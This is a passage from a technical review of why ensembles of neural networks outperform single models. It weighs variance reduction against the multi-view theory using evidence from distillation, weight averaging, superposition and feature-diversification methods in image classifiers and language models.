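Suppose a single model's error, S, is 1 and the shared error, C, is 0.6. Averaging two models gives a loss of 0.8, averaging four gives 0.7 and averaging ten gives 0.64, but the loss never falls below 0.6. The difference S − C is the variance across seeds, the part of the error that changes from run to run.

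In the theory, if each model has as many random features as there are training examples, the error specific to each model eventually grows with training time, because the model fits chance patterns in its own random matrix and the training set. The error the models share stays bounded. Training should therefore stop early for a single model but can often continue longer for a large ensemble, because averaging removes most of the growing error.

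This could explain why the best members for a large ensemble in *Pre-training under infinite compute* were not the best models on their own. With twice the epochs and half the weight decay, a single model's loss rose from 3.57 to 3.71, while the ensemble's limiting loss fell to 3.27. The shared-error formula accounts for this without assuming that the models learned more varied views, because the new settings raised each model's own loss and lowered the loss the models share. The formula is exact only for squared error, but Yang and colleagues show that a language model's loss approximately follows the same 1/K rule. The table applies the formula to the two settings.

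| Number of models | Settings best for a single model | Twice the epochs, half the weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.38 |
| 8 | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| Unlimited | 3.34 | 3.27 |

The calculated values in the last column for four and eight models are close to the measured ones, 3.37 and 3.32. This agreement is not evidence against the multi-view theory, because the formula follows from algebra and holds whatever makes the models differ. In the example with wheels and headlights, the expected shared error is zero and the loss falls as 1/K whether the networks lack a feature or weight it wrongly.

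The models in the random-feature theory also have different features, because each has its own random matrix, so a linear probe could learn more from two models together than from one. The theory shows that averaging can produce a gain even when the models don't learn features, so the gain doesn't require a process by which training picks one view and neglects another.

Yang and colleagues also trained language models on up to 100 million tokens of web text. An ensemble of four models, each with 85 million parameters excluding embeddings, beat one model that was twice as wide and had as many parameters as all four together. The gap in loss was 0.16 nats per token. A nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms, so this difference means that the ensemble gave the correct next token a probability about 17% higher on average. Across six model designs, ensembles of four had a loss 0.12 to 0.20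 nats lower than a wider or deeper single model.

In a separate test with 20 models trained on 20 million tokens, the part of the loss that averaging could remove stayed nearly constant for the first 1,000 steps, or about six and a half epochs. By epoch 40, it had grown about tenfold. This growth fits the idea that training repeatedly on the same data increases each model's own error, but it would also fit a multi-view account in which the models memorise the examples that could have taught them the missing views.

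The comparison with the wider model has a weakness, because none of these models used weight decay. Its absence hurts large models most when they see the same text many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tuning the weight decay lowered the best loss that single models could reach from about 3.75 to 3.43. Part of the 0.16 nats may come from poor regularisation of the wider model. Yang and colleagues say that applying their theory quantitatively to language models would require accounting for feature learning.

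### The case against variance

Allen-Zhu and Li argued that, for image classifiers, averaging does more than reduce variance. One of their arguments is that averaging helped even though accuracy hardly varied between seeds.

This argument fails because networks' predictions can vary even when their accuracy doesn't. Suppose ten networks each misclassify a different tenth of the test images. All have an accuracy of exactly 90%, but their errors fall on different images, so averaging their predictions could correct every error.

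Their experiment with random inputs is a better argument. Averaging barely improved accuracy when the inputs came from a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions, even though the accuracy of single networks varied more there than on CIFAR-100, typically with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 point. Allen-Zhu and Li also repeated the experiment with 10% label noise. Fitting wrong labels is a standard source of variance, so averaging should have helped if reducing variance were enough to improve accuracy. But the ensembles scored between 4.3 points below and 0.9 points above the best single network.

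The networks may have made mostly the same errors. Under the shared-error formula, if a network's own error is 1 and the shared error is 0.98, averaging any number of networks reduces the error by at most 2%. Networks trained on the same wrong labels could well share the errors those labels cause. The result is therefore consistent with both accounts.

Allen-Zhu and Li also note that lower variance can reduce the loss without reducing classification error. For example, suppose each network ignores the input and gives a probability of 90% to one of two classes, chosen at random. The loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, half the time and −ln 0.1, or 2.30, the other half, so the average is 1.20. Averaging many such networks gives each class a probability of about 50%. This removes the overconfidence and lowers the loss to 0.69, but accuracy stays at 50%.

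This matters for language models because most of the evidence about them concerns loss. If the ensemble's advantage came from lower confidence alone, making a single model less confident would give the same gain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this correction on 45 checkpoints of public language models, and it lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. At a loss of 3.57, that percentage would be about 0.01, far less than the 0.23 that averaging could gain in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. The comparison is rough because models that have seen the same text sixteen times may be more overconfident than the public ones.

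The ensembles in *Pre-training under infinite compute* also answered more questions correctly than single models. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, one model with 300 million parameters averaged 58.5% and an ensemble of five averaged 63.0%. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters, almost as many as the five together, averaged 60.7%. The standard error of each figure was about 0.7 points. Ensembling therefore improved accuracy as well as loss, so the objection about classification error isn't enough to dismiss the language-model evidence. But the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the models have different features or use the same ones with different errors.

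### The control with fixed features

The most informative of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments compares ordinary networks with models whose features can't change. For each input, they computed how much the output of a network with random starting weights would change with a small change in each weight. They used these numbers as fixed features and trained only a linear function of them. This approximates a network whose weights barely move during training. In another version, they froze all the layers except the last.

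They then compared two ways of using ten such models. The first is to train each model separately and average the outputs. The second is to add up the ten outputs from the start and train the sum as a single model. The table shows the test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the fixed features | Best single model | Average of ten | Ten trained as a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, all weights | 64.36% | 67.38% | 69.37% |
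| Small ResNet, all weights | 69.15% | 73.29% | 74.71% |
| Wider small ResNet, last layer only | 42.17% | 48.60% | 53.17% |

Averaging helped in every case, which confirms on photographs what Yang and colleagues derived for their theoretical models. Training the sum of the networks helped even more. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that these ensembles do better mainly because they have more features to combine, and that one large model can combine them better than ten separate ones.

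With ordinary networks, which do learn features, averaging separately trained networks beat training their sum jointly. The random-feature theory doesn't predict this reversal, so it can't fully explain the gain in image classifiers. Something about feature learning must matter, but the reversal doesn't show what. Networks trained separately may learn different views, or they may learn the same features with errors that joint training would have made more alike.

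### When an ensemble beats a larger network

In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) derived a general result that agrees with this control. They studied models with fixed random features and a ridge penalty, which penalises the squared size of the trained weights. They divided a fixed total number of features equally among K models and tuned the penalty for each K. In the limit they analysed, the lowest possible error always increases with K, so a single large model is best.

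An ensemble also reduces variance in their setting, by a factor of K. But if one adjusts the penalty to keep the rest of the error constant, enlarging a single model reduces the variance even faster. They confirmed the result on CIFAR-10 images sorted into two groups. Splitting the features increased the error only slightly as long as each model still had many more features than training examples.

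So no ensemble of such models can beat a single model with infinitely many features and the best penalty. Fixed features alone therefore make it hard to explain the result in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, where an ensemble of eight language models reached a loss of 3.32, well below the estimated limit of 3.43 for single models. Ruben and colleagues suggest that a deep ensemble can break their rule only through overfitting at a badly chosen penalty or through feature learning. *Pre-training under infinite compute* did tune the weight decay, though only in steps of a factor of two, and weight decay in a deep network isn't quite the same as a ridge penalty. Its result is still better evidence that feature learning matters than the 0.16-nat gain reported by Yang and colleagues, whose single model had no weight decay.

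In Yang and colleagues' simulations of random-feature models, an ensemble eventually beat a wider single model when no model could have more features than there were training examples. When they allowed a single model sixteen times as many features as examples, it beat ensembles of up to 32 narrower models at large computing budgets.

Ensembles of language models don't always beat a larger model either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs and triples of models with two kinds of single model. One kind had as many parameters as the whole ensemble and trained on the same data. The other used the same training compute as the ensemble, which for a pair ideally meant about 1.4 times the parameters and 1.4 times the data of each member. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model in both comparisons, though the gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

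The gap narrows because the errors that models share shrink faster with size than the disagreement between them. In a family of models trained on a web dataset called C4, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated that the disagreement falls in proportion to N^(−0.162), where N is model size, and the ensemble's remaining avoidable loss in proportion to N^(−0.240). Making each model ten times larger would reduce the disagreement by 31% and the remaining loss by 42%. The falling disagreement agrees with the finding of Fehlauer and colleagues that larger models end up with more similar predictions.

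Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use such trends to derive a size above which an ensemble should beat the larger model. For a pair from the C4 family, the size they calculate is about 1.6 times higher if the larger model also gets more data. This size is very uncertain because it depends on the small difference between two fitted exponents. A 10% error in the ratio of the fitted constants would change it almost threefold. On specialised text, such as chess games and music notation, the spread was up to several times larger, and some ensembles did beat the larger model.

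*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* also found that ensembles of narrow networks did worse than one wide network. Averaging removed the variance caused by the networks' different starting weights, but the narrow ones shared an error that the wide one didn't have.

The results probably conflict mainly because the training data was repeated more in some studies than in others. The ensembles that beat larger models were trained with many passes over the same small body of text, while the public models were trained on far more text with much less repetition. This difference fits the multi-view theory, which depends on repeated examples. It fits the variance account equally well, because repetition also increases the error specific to each model.

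### Experiments that could separate the two accounts

If differences between learned features caused most of the variance across seeds, one would expect more feature learning, meaning larger changes to the features during training, to increase that variance. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) reports that in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, stronger feature learning altered the representation and reduced the variance of the logits, while accuracy hardly changed. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) found a similar effect in networks that learned simple polynomials. Variance from the starting weights made these networks worse than infinitely wide ones once the dataset was large enough, and stronger feature learning raised the dataset size at which this happened. A model with random features reproduced the general pattern.

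These results are some evidence against the idea that different features are the main source of variance. They don't test the multi-view theory directly, because a polynomial has no obvious redundant views and neither experiment showed which features the networks had learned.

Another approach is to let the networks share part of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that read text character by character, copied them partway through, and continued training each copy with a different data order. According to the fitted trend, copies that separated halfway through training had about 63% less spread than fully independent models. Copies that separated after a tenth of the training had about 31% less.

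If an early lead decided most of the views a network learns, copies that shared the first tenth of training should have learned mostly the same views, and the spread between them should have shrunk more than it did. So much of the disagreement seems to arise later. But a language model may keep learning new features throughout training, so the copies could still have learned different ones after they separated.

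The joined probe described earlier would show whether networks differ only in how they weight their features. If a probe on the joined representations did no better than a probe on each network alone, the gain from averaging would have come from the final layers. Zhang and Bottou's joined image classifiers did better, so the final layers can't account for the whole gain there, although the hidden layers might still contain noisy versions of the same features. None of the language-model studies discussed here ran this test.

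The direct test proposed earlier for the multi-view theory, which uses two known features that are equally easy to learn, could also show whether the gain comes from missing views or from noise. For each class, one would use the probes to sort the networks into those that learned the first feature and those that learned the second, then compare the gain from averaging pairs within a group with the gain from averaging pairs across groups. The multi-view theory predicts a large gain when the two networks learned different features and almost none when they learned the same one. If noise causes the gain, it should be about the same for both kinds of pair. None of the studies discussed here made this comparison, for images or for text.

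## Can one network hold the features that several learn?

One network can usually hold much of what several networks learn, but it rarely learns that much from ordinary labels. A network may lack a feature because it has no room, meaning that no setting of its weights would represent the feature along with all the others it needs, or because it has room but training never pushes it to learn the feature. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation, since networks of the same size improve when researchers change only what the networks are trained on. These networks still recover only part of an ensemble's advantage over a single network, and lack of room may explain some of the remaining gap.

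### Room or training signal?

Allen-Zhu and Li compared two ways of training ten copies of ResNet-28-2, a fairly narrow image classifier, on CIFAR-100. Training the copies separately and averaging their outputs gave 81.13% accuracy. Training them as one large network, with a single loss on the combined output, gave 73.18%, which is lower than the 76.38% of a single copy. Both versions have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so the large network could represent a solution about eight points more accurate than the one joint training produced.

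The large network was trained with the same settings as a single copy, so better settings might narrow the gap. The gap was also smaller for wider networks. Four jointly trained copies of ResNet-28-10, which is five times as wide, reached 81.83%, slightly above the 81.51% of one copy but well below the 84.69% from averaging ten. Joint training lowered the loss of the language models described earlier by only 0.02.

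Ten copies of a network can together hold all the features they learn, but a single copy might not have the capacity for all of them. Distillation can test whether it does, because the student can have the same architecture as each member of the ensemble.

A network with fixed random features can reweight them but cannot create the ones it lacks. In the control described earlier, averaging ten small ResNets of this kind improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a student with fixed features, trained to match the ensemble, reached only 68.82%, slightly below the best single model's 69.15%. Ordinary networks can change their features, and they do gain from distillation.

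### How distillation conveys a missing view

In the toy case described earlier, the headlights in a photograph of a car can look a little like a cat's eyes. A network that recognises cats only by their ears gives the headlights no score for "cat". An ensemble gives them a small score, because some of its members recognise cats by their eyes. The student has to learn the eye feature to match the ensemble on this photograph.

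Suppose the ensemble's scores are 20 for "car" and 1 for "cat", and the student's are 20 and 0. Both sets of scores give "cat" a probability below one in a hundred million, so matching the probabilities directly would teach the student almost nothing. Distillation therefore usually divides all scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. With a temperature of 10, the ensemble gives "cat" 13.0% and the student gives it 11.9%. Apart from a constant, the change to a neuron that adds to the "cat" score is now proportional to

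(t − p) σ′(z) x,

where t is the ensemble's probability for "cat", p is the student's, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the earlier formula for a single photograph. Since t − p is positive, training strengthens the neuron's response to the eye-like headlights. With the ordinary label "car", t would be 0 and training would weaken that response. The push also continues after the student classifies the photograph correctly, and stops only when its scores match the ensemble's.

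Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this works in their formal setting. The student has as many neurons as one member of the ensemble, starts from new random weights, and learns from both the labels and the ensemble's outputs on the same training examples. Its test error is almost certainly at most 0.001µ, where µ is the share of single-view data. The ensemble has the same bound, while a network trained on labels alone has an error of about 0.5µ. The student can reach such a low error only by learning both views of nearly every class, so a lack of neurons is not why networks trained on labels alone miss views in this setting.

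The proof covers a modified form of distillation that caps large scores. The part of the update that matches the ensemble only raises scores that are too low, and it uses a much higher learning rate than the part that fits the labels.

In the self-distillation theorem, two networks of the same design, F and G, start from independent random weights and train on the labels. F then continues training to match G's outputs. For about half of the classes, G has learned the view that F missed, so F ends with both views of those classes and one view of the rest. F should then fail on a quarter of the single-view data instead of half, and the theorem bounds its error at 0.26µ. The result requires the two views of each class to be about equally strong, since otherwise F and G would mostly learn the same ones.

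### Distilling image classifiers

The table gives Allen-Zhu and Li's CIFAR-100 test accuracies, in percent, and the share of the ensemble's gain that the distilled network kept. The first number in each network's name is its depth, and the second is its width relative to the basic design.

| Network | Single | Ensemble of ten | Distilled from the ensemble | Share of gain kept | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
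| ResNet-34 | 71.66 | 76.85 | 73.74 | 40% | 73.14 |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01 | 81.48 | 79.23 | 50% | 79.07 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38 | 81.13 | 79.03 | 56% | 78.12 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51 | 84.69 | 83.81 | 72% | 83.56 |
| ResNet-22-10 | 81.17 | 84.33 | 83.71 | 80% | 83.26 |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03 | 83.18 | 82.67 | 84% | 82.25 |

Every network design could represent a better classifier than the one it learned from labels. The distilled networks were trained on the same photographs with different targets.

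It is less clear that the gain came from missing views. With two equal views per class, a single teacher should give half the improvement that a full ensemble gives. In the table, self-distillation gave between 66% and 93% of the ensemble's improvement. The theory is consistent with this if classes have many views and each network learns most of them. If a network learns a fraction f of equally useful views, self-distillation reduces the missing share from 1 − f to (1 − f)², and this reduction is a fraction f of the largest possible one. But the same figures would arise if graded targets helped for some reason unrelated to views, because targets from one network would then work almost as well as targets from ten.

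Allen-Zhu and Li also distilled the ensemble of ResNet-28-2s into ten students that differed only in their seed. The students averaged 78.94%, and an ensemble of them reached 80.35%, a gain of 1.4 points compared with 4.75 for the original networks. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the students had learned most of the ensemble's features and so had less to gain from one another. The smaller gain fits the theory, but students that had merely copied the same teacher's outputs would also make more similar errors and so benefit less from averaging. Only probes could show whether each student had acquired features that the original networks lacked.

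### The challenge from flat minima

Pham and colleagues found that repeated self-distillation mostly failed to bring steady gains. They explain the first round's success differently, arguing that it leads the network to a flatter minimum, a set of weights around which small changes barely raise the loss. Other researchers have found that flatter minima often go with better accuracy on new data.

To measure flatness, they estimated the curvature of the loss around the final weights, both in the most sharply curved direction and summed over all directions. On CIFAR-10, one round of self-distillation lowered both measures. In further rounds, both fluctuated around the same level, much as accuracy did. This similarity between the changes in curvature and accuracy is the best evidence for their explanation.

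Other results from the same paper fit it less well. On photographs of house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% vs. 95.23%), but its minimum was slightly sharper by both measures. The second student had less than half the total curvature of the first but was less accurate. On CIFAR-10, self-distilled students had flatter minima than a network trained with a method that explicitly seeks flatness, but without strong augmentation, that network was more accurate (96.25% vs. about 95.8%).

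Curvature is also an awkward explanation because rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can change the curvature without changing the network's function. Even if distillation does lead to flatter minima, it could do so by teaching the network more views, so both explanations could be true.

Students' outputs grew closer to their teachers' with every round, which is a stronger point against the multi-view reading. If each new student kept its teacher's views and added some of its own, we would expect students to keep differing from their teachers for more rounds. Pham and colleagues also found that averaging the outputs of the first network and its successive students worked less well than averaging those of independently trained networks.

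They say another result contradicts the theory. When they enlarged the teacher ensemble from two networks to nine, the student improved but never matched the ensemble. This does conflict with the theorem's prediction of almost complete transfer, but a real student could fall short for several reasons, and the theory also predicts that more teachers will help.

### Distilling language models

*Pre-training under infinite compute* gives the best evidence that a small network has room for more than it normally learns. The team distilled eight 300-million-parameter language models into one 300-million-parameter model. The best single model trained only on the original text had a loss of 3.57, and the eight models together had a loss of 3.32. The distilled model reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the improvement.

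The student also beat 3.43, the estimated limit for single models trained directly on the text. So a model with 300 million parameters can represent a better predictor than direct training seems likely to find at any model size. On the three sets of multiple-choice questions described earlier, the student averaged 62.2%, close to the 63.0% averaged by an ensemble of five models.

The team had the teachers generate text and trained the student from scratch on nine parts generated text to one part real text, rather than training it to match the teachers' probabilities directly. If a teacher gives a word a probability of 10%, the word follows in about a tenth of the samples from that context, so word frequencies in the generated text reflect the teacher's probabilities. The student performed better when trained on text from the individual teachers than on text from the averaged ensemble.

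Unlike graded labels on old examples, generated text also supplies billions of words in new contexts, so the student can't simply memorise the leftover examples, as networks do in the multi-view theory. The student may therefore have learned additional features because the new text kept it learning, and not because the teachers' outputs revealed anything the labels hid. In either case, the student had enough capacity to hold the features it learned.

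Training a student on text from a single teacher also worked surprisingly well. The team trained one model with the settings that suited large ensembles, and its loss was 3.71. A student of the same size, trained on a mixture of real text and this teacher's text, reached 3.43. That is 0.14 better than the best single model trained directly, and more than half of the 0.25 gained with eight models. Using a much better teacher, with a loss of 3.57, made almost no difference to the student's loss, which was 3.44.

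The real text was essential, because a student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, much worse than its teacher's. Following Allen-Zhu and Li, the team interprets self-distillation as an implicit ensemble of teacher and student, but they measured only losses and accuracies. The student may have combined two sets of features, or the generated text may have made it harder for the student to overfit.

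### Averaging the weights

Averaging the weights of several networks would produce a single network without further training. This usually fails for networks that start from different random weights, because their neurons are in different positions. For example, one network's first neuron might detect wheels, with weights w₁, and its second might detect headlights, with weights w₂. An otherwise identical network might have the two neurons in the opposite order. After averaging, both neurons have the weights (w₁ + w₂)/2, so neither properly detects wheels or headlights.

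*Pre-training under infinite compute* averaged the weights of two and of four separately pretrained language models. The averaged models scored 35.4% and 34.7%, respectively, on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives about 33%.

Weight averaging works when the networks share a trained starting point. In another experiment, the team continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a public language model, on four billion tokens of mathematical text. A single run averaged 35.8% across three mathematics benchmarks. Averaging the outputs of eight runs gave 40.6%, and averaging their weights gave 41.3%. The weight-averaged network is the same size as one member, so a single network can provide the full benefit of this ensemble.

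The result is limited evidence about whether one network can hold different features, because the eight runs inherited most of their features from the same model. The changes that each run made may also have been partly noise that averaging removed.

### How many features fit in one layer?

If a linear readout has to recover every feature exactly, a layer of n neurons can carry at most n independent features. It can carry many more if the features share directions and some error is acceptable, which researchers call superposition. Suppose each feature i has a direction dᵢ of length 1, and the layer's activations are the sum of the active features' strengths zᵢ times their directions. Reading feature j along its own direction gives

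zⱼ + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·dⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other features. The sum is interference. It vanishes when all directions are at right angles, which is possible for only n of them. If the directions are random, each product dᵢ·dⱼ has a typical size of 1/√n. With k other features active at strength 1, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/n).

For example, suppose a layer of 512 neurons stores 10,000 features in random directions, and a feature counts as present if its reading is above one half. With ten features active at once, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.14, and about two absent features would be wrongly counted as present. With twenty active, almost sixty would be. Training could produce better directions than random ones, but a layer can still store a very large number of rare features and represent far fewer at once.

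This makes the features of several networks harder to combine than you would expect from their number alone. Wheels and headlights usually appear in the same photographs, so a network that combines the features of ten others has more features active on each input, and they interfere with each other more.

The image classifiers discussed earlier nevertheless seem to have had spare capacity, since a random tenth of a layer's neurons was enough for some tasks. Extra capacity alone did not give Zhang and Bottou's wider networks richer features on iNaturalist.

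### What distillation loses

The gain lost in distillation could reflect the student's limited capacity, imperfect training or too little data from the teacher. The strongest sign of limited capacity is that wider students kept a larger share of the gain. With 28 layers, the share rose from 56% to 72% when the students were five times as wide, and with 34 layers it rose from 40% to 50% when the width doubled. But wider networks may also be easier to train, and the teachers were wider too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the student's capacity.

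A student can fall well short of its teacher even when it has enough capacity. The language model trained only on generated text had the same design as its teacher, so it could represent the teacher's function. Yet after training on 6.7 billion tokens of the teacher's text, without any repetition, its loss was 0.36 higher. Imperfect training or insufficient data must explain that gap. The same causes could easily explain why the student of the eight models fell short by 0.04, especially since the team had a limited supply of generated text and may have trained this student on some of it up to three times.

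Too little data is also a plausible cause for image classifiers. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training photographs, and the ensemble classifies almost all of them correctly, so the student can learn how the ensemble behaves on other photographs only from small differences in the ensemble's scores on the training photographs.

A typical student among the ten distilled ResNet-28-2s was 2.2 points less accurate than the original ensemble, and averaging the students recovered 1.4 of those points. Students got right much of what another got wrong, so most of the loss doesn't come from examples that this architecture always gets wrong. Limited capacity might still explain the loss if each seed leads the network to keep a different selection of features. One could test this by distilling one ensemble into students of several widths, using increasing amounts of teacher data. If the accuracy gap stopped shrinking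 with more data and longer training but shrank with width, that would point to capacity.

### Training one network to collect more features

Some methods try to find different features deliberately instead of relying on the seed. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, first train a network in the ordinary way and divide the training examples into those it classified correctly and those it got wrong. They then train a second network f to minimise its loss on whichever group it does worse on,

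min over f of max over g of L_g(f),

where L_g(f) is the average loss on group g. The features of the first network don't solve this problem, since they fail on one of the groups. Further rounds add more groups. Finally, one network learns to reproduce the answers of all the others, with a shared representation and a separate linear classifier for each.

Their first test was to decide whether a coloured digit is below five. In training, colour predicted the noisy labels better than shape did, but the test data reversed the relation between colour and label. On the examples that a colour-based network got wrong, shape still matched the label about three quarters of the time, so the second round favoured shape.

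Ordinary training reached 27.3% on the test digits. Training only a classifier on top of the combined representation raised this to 35.6%, so the classifier still relied more on colour even though the shape feature was available. With the same representation, six methods designed to ignore unstable features reached 68% to 70%, compared with 44% to 54% when they started from random weights. A network trained without colour reached 72.1%. These comparisons are somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the training settings using the test results.

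The test on tumour images from different hospitals is more convincing because its settings were chosen without using the test hospital. At that hospital, ordinary networks averaged 66.6% and networks from the second round averaged 73.2%. A classifier on the representation that combined both rounds reached 78.2%, about as well as the twenty joined networks that Zhang and Bottou later tested on the same task, which reached 76.5%. One network could therefore hold useful features from two. Looking for features that correct earlier mistakes seems far more efficient than changing the seed and hoping for different ones.

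A third round lowered accuracy to 72.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the third network's weaker features, which had an accuracy of 61.8% on their own, and to the final network having to fit more features into a representation of the same size. The experiment doesn't show how much the limited size contributed.

Zhang and Bottou's two-stage fine-tuning trains each network separately on the new task before joining them. This worked much better than fine-tuning the joined networks together, but it keeps all the networks, so it doesn't fit their features into one network of ordinary size.

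Codistillation trains several networks at once and adds a penalty when their predictions differ. Each network i minimises

L(y, fᵢ) + α · (average over j ≠ i of D(fᵢ, fⱼ)),

where L is the ordinary loss for the label y, D measures the difference between two predictions and α sets the strength of the penalty. Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training*, used it mainly to reduce communication between processors. Two ResNet-50s trained this way reached about 76.1% on ImageNet, the same as one network trained on the same total number of processors. Each of the two processed half as many images per step, so the other's predictions seem to have made up for the missing images.

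Four networks did no better than two on ImageNet, but somewhat better on a translation task. Sodhani and colleagues suggest that more networks help only if they can learn distinct useful features. The penalty may limit this because it pulls the networks' predictions together from the start of training, before the networks have had time to learn different features. Ordinary distillation starts only after the teachers have finished training.

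Very large dropout during fine-tuning is another way to reward features that would otherwise be redundant. If training randomly sets 90% of the activations in the last hidden layer to zero, a feature carried by one neuron is available in only 10% of cases. If ten neurons each carry a feature sufficient for the correct prediction, at least one survives in 65% of cases, so the additional features lower the training loss. Such a high rate suits fine-tuning because a pretrained network already has many features. But ten copies of a wheel detector would give the same protection as ten different features, so dropout alone doesn't guarantee variety.

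Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, combine distillation with ensembles for language models that see the same text many times. They save a copy of the model every two epochs, after lowering the learning rate, and then raise the rate again so that the weights move elsewhere. After the first few copies, each new one also learns from its predecessor, with the loss

(1 − α)L + αT²D,

where L is the loss on the real text, D is the divergence from the predecessor's predictions at temperature T, and α sets the balance. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients that a high temperature causes. Finally, they fit a weight for each copy on text held back from training and average the copies' predictions.

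They tested this on a model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens of text. With 256 epochs in total, two runs produced 128 copies, whose weighted average had a loss of 3.003. Averaging eight independently trained models with the same total number of epochs gave a loss of 3.048. The new method matched the 3.048 loss after about 56 epochs, and with up to about 128 epochs in total, a single run worked better than several. One run can therefore pass through many solutions different enough that averaging them helps, without a new seed for each.

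However, the improvement was in the ensemble, not in any single copy. The best result used all 128 copies, although 16 did almost as well. The fitted weights favoured some copies that were not the best individually but complemented the others. The last copy learned from its predecessors but did not pick up everything useful in them.
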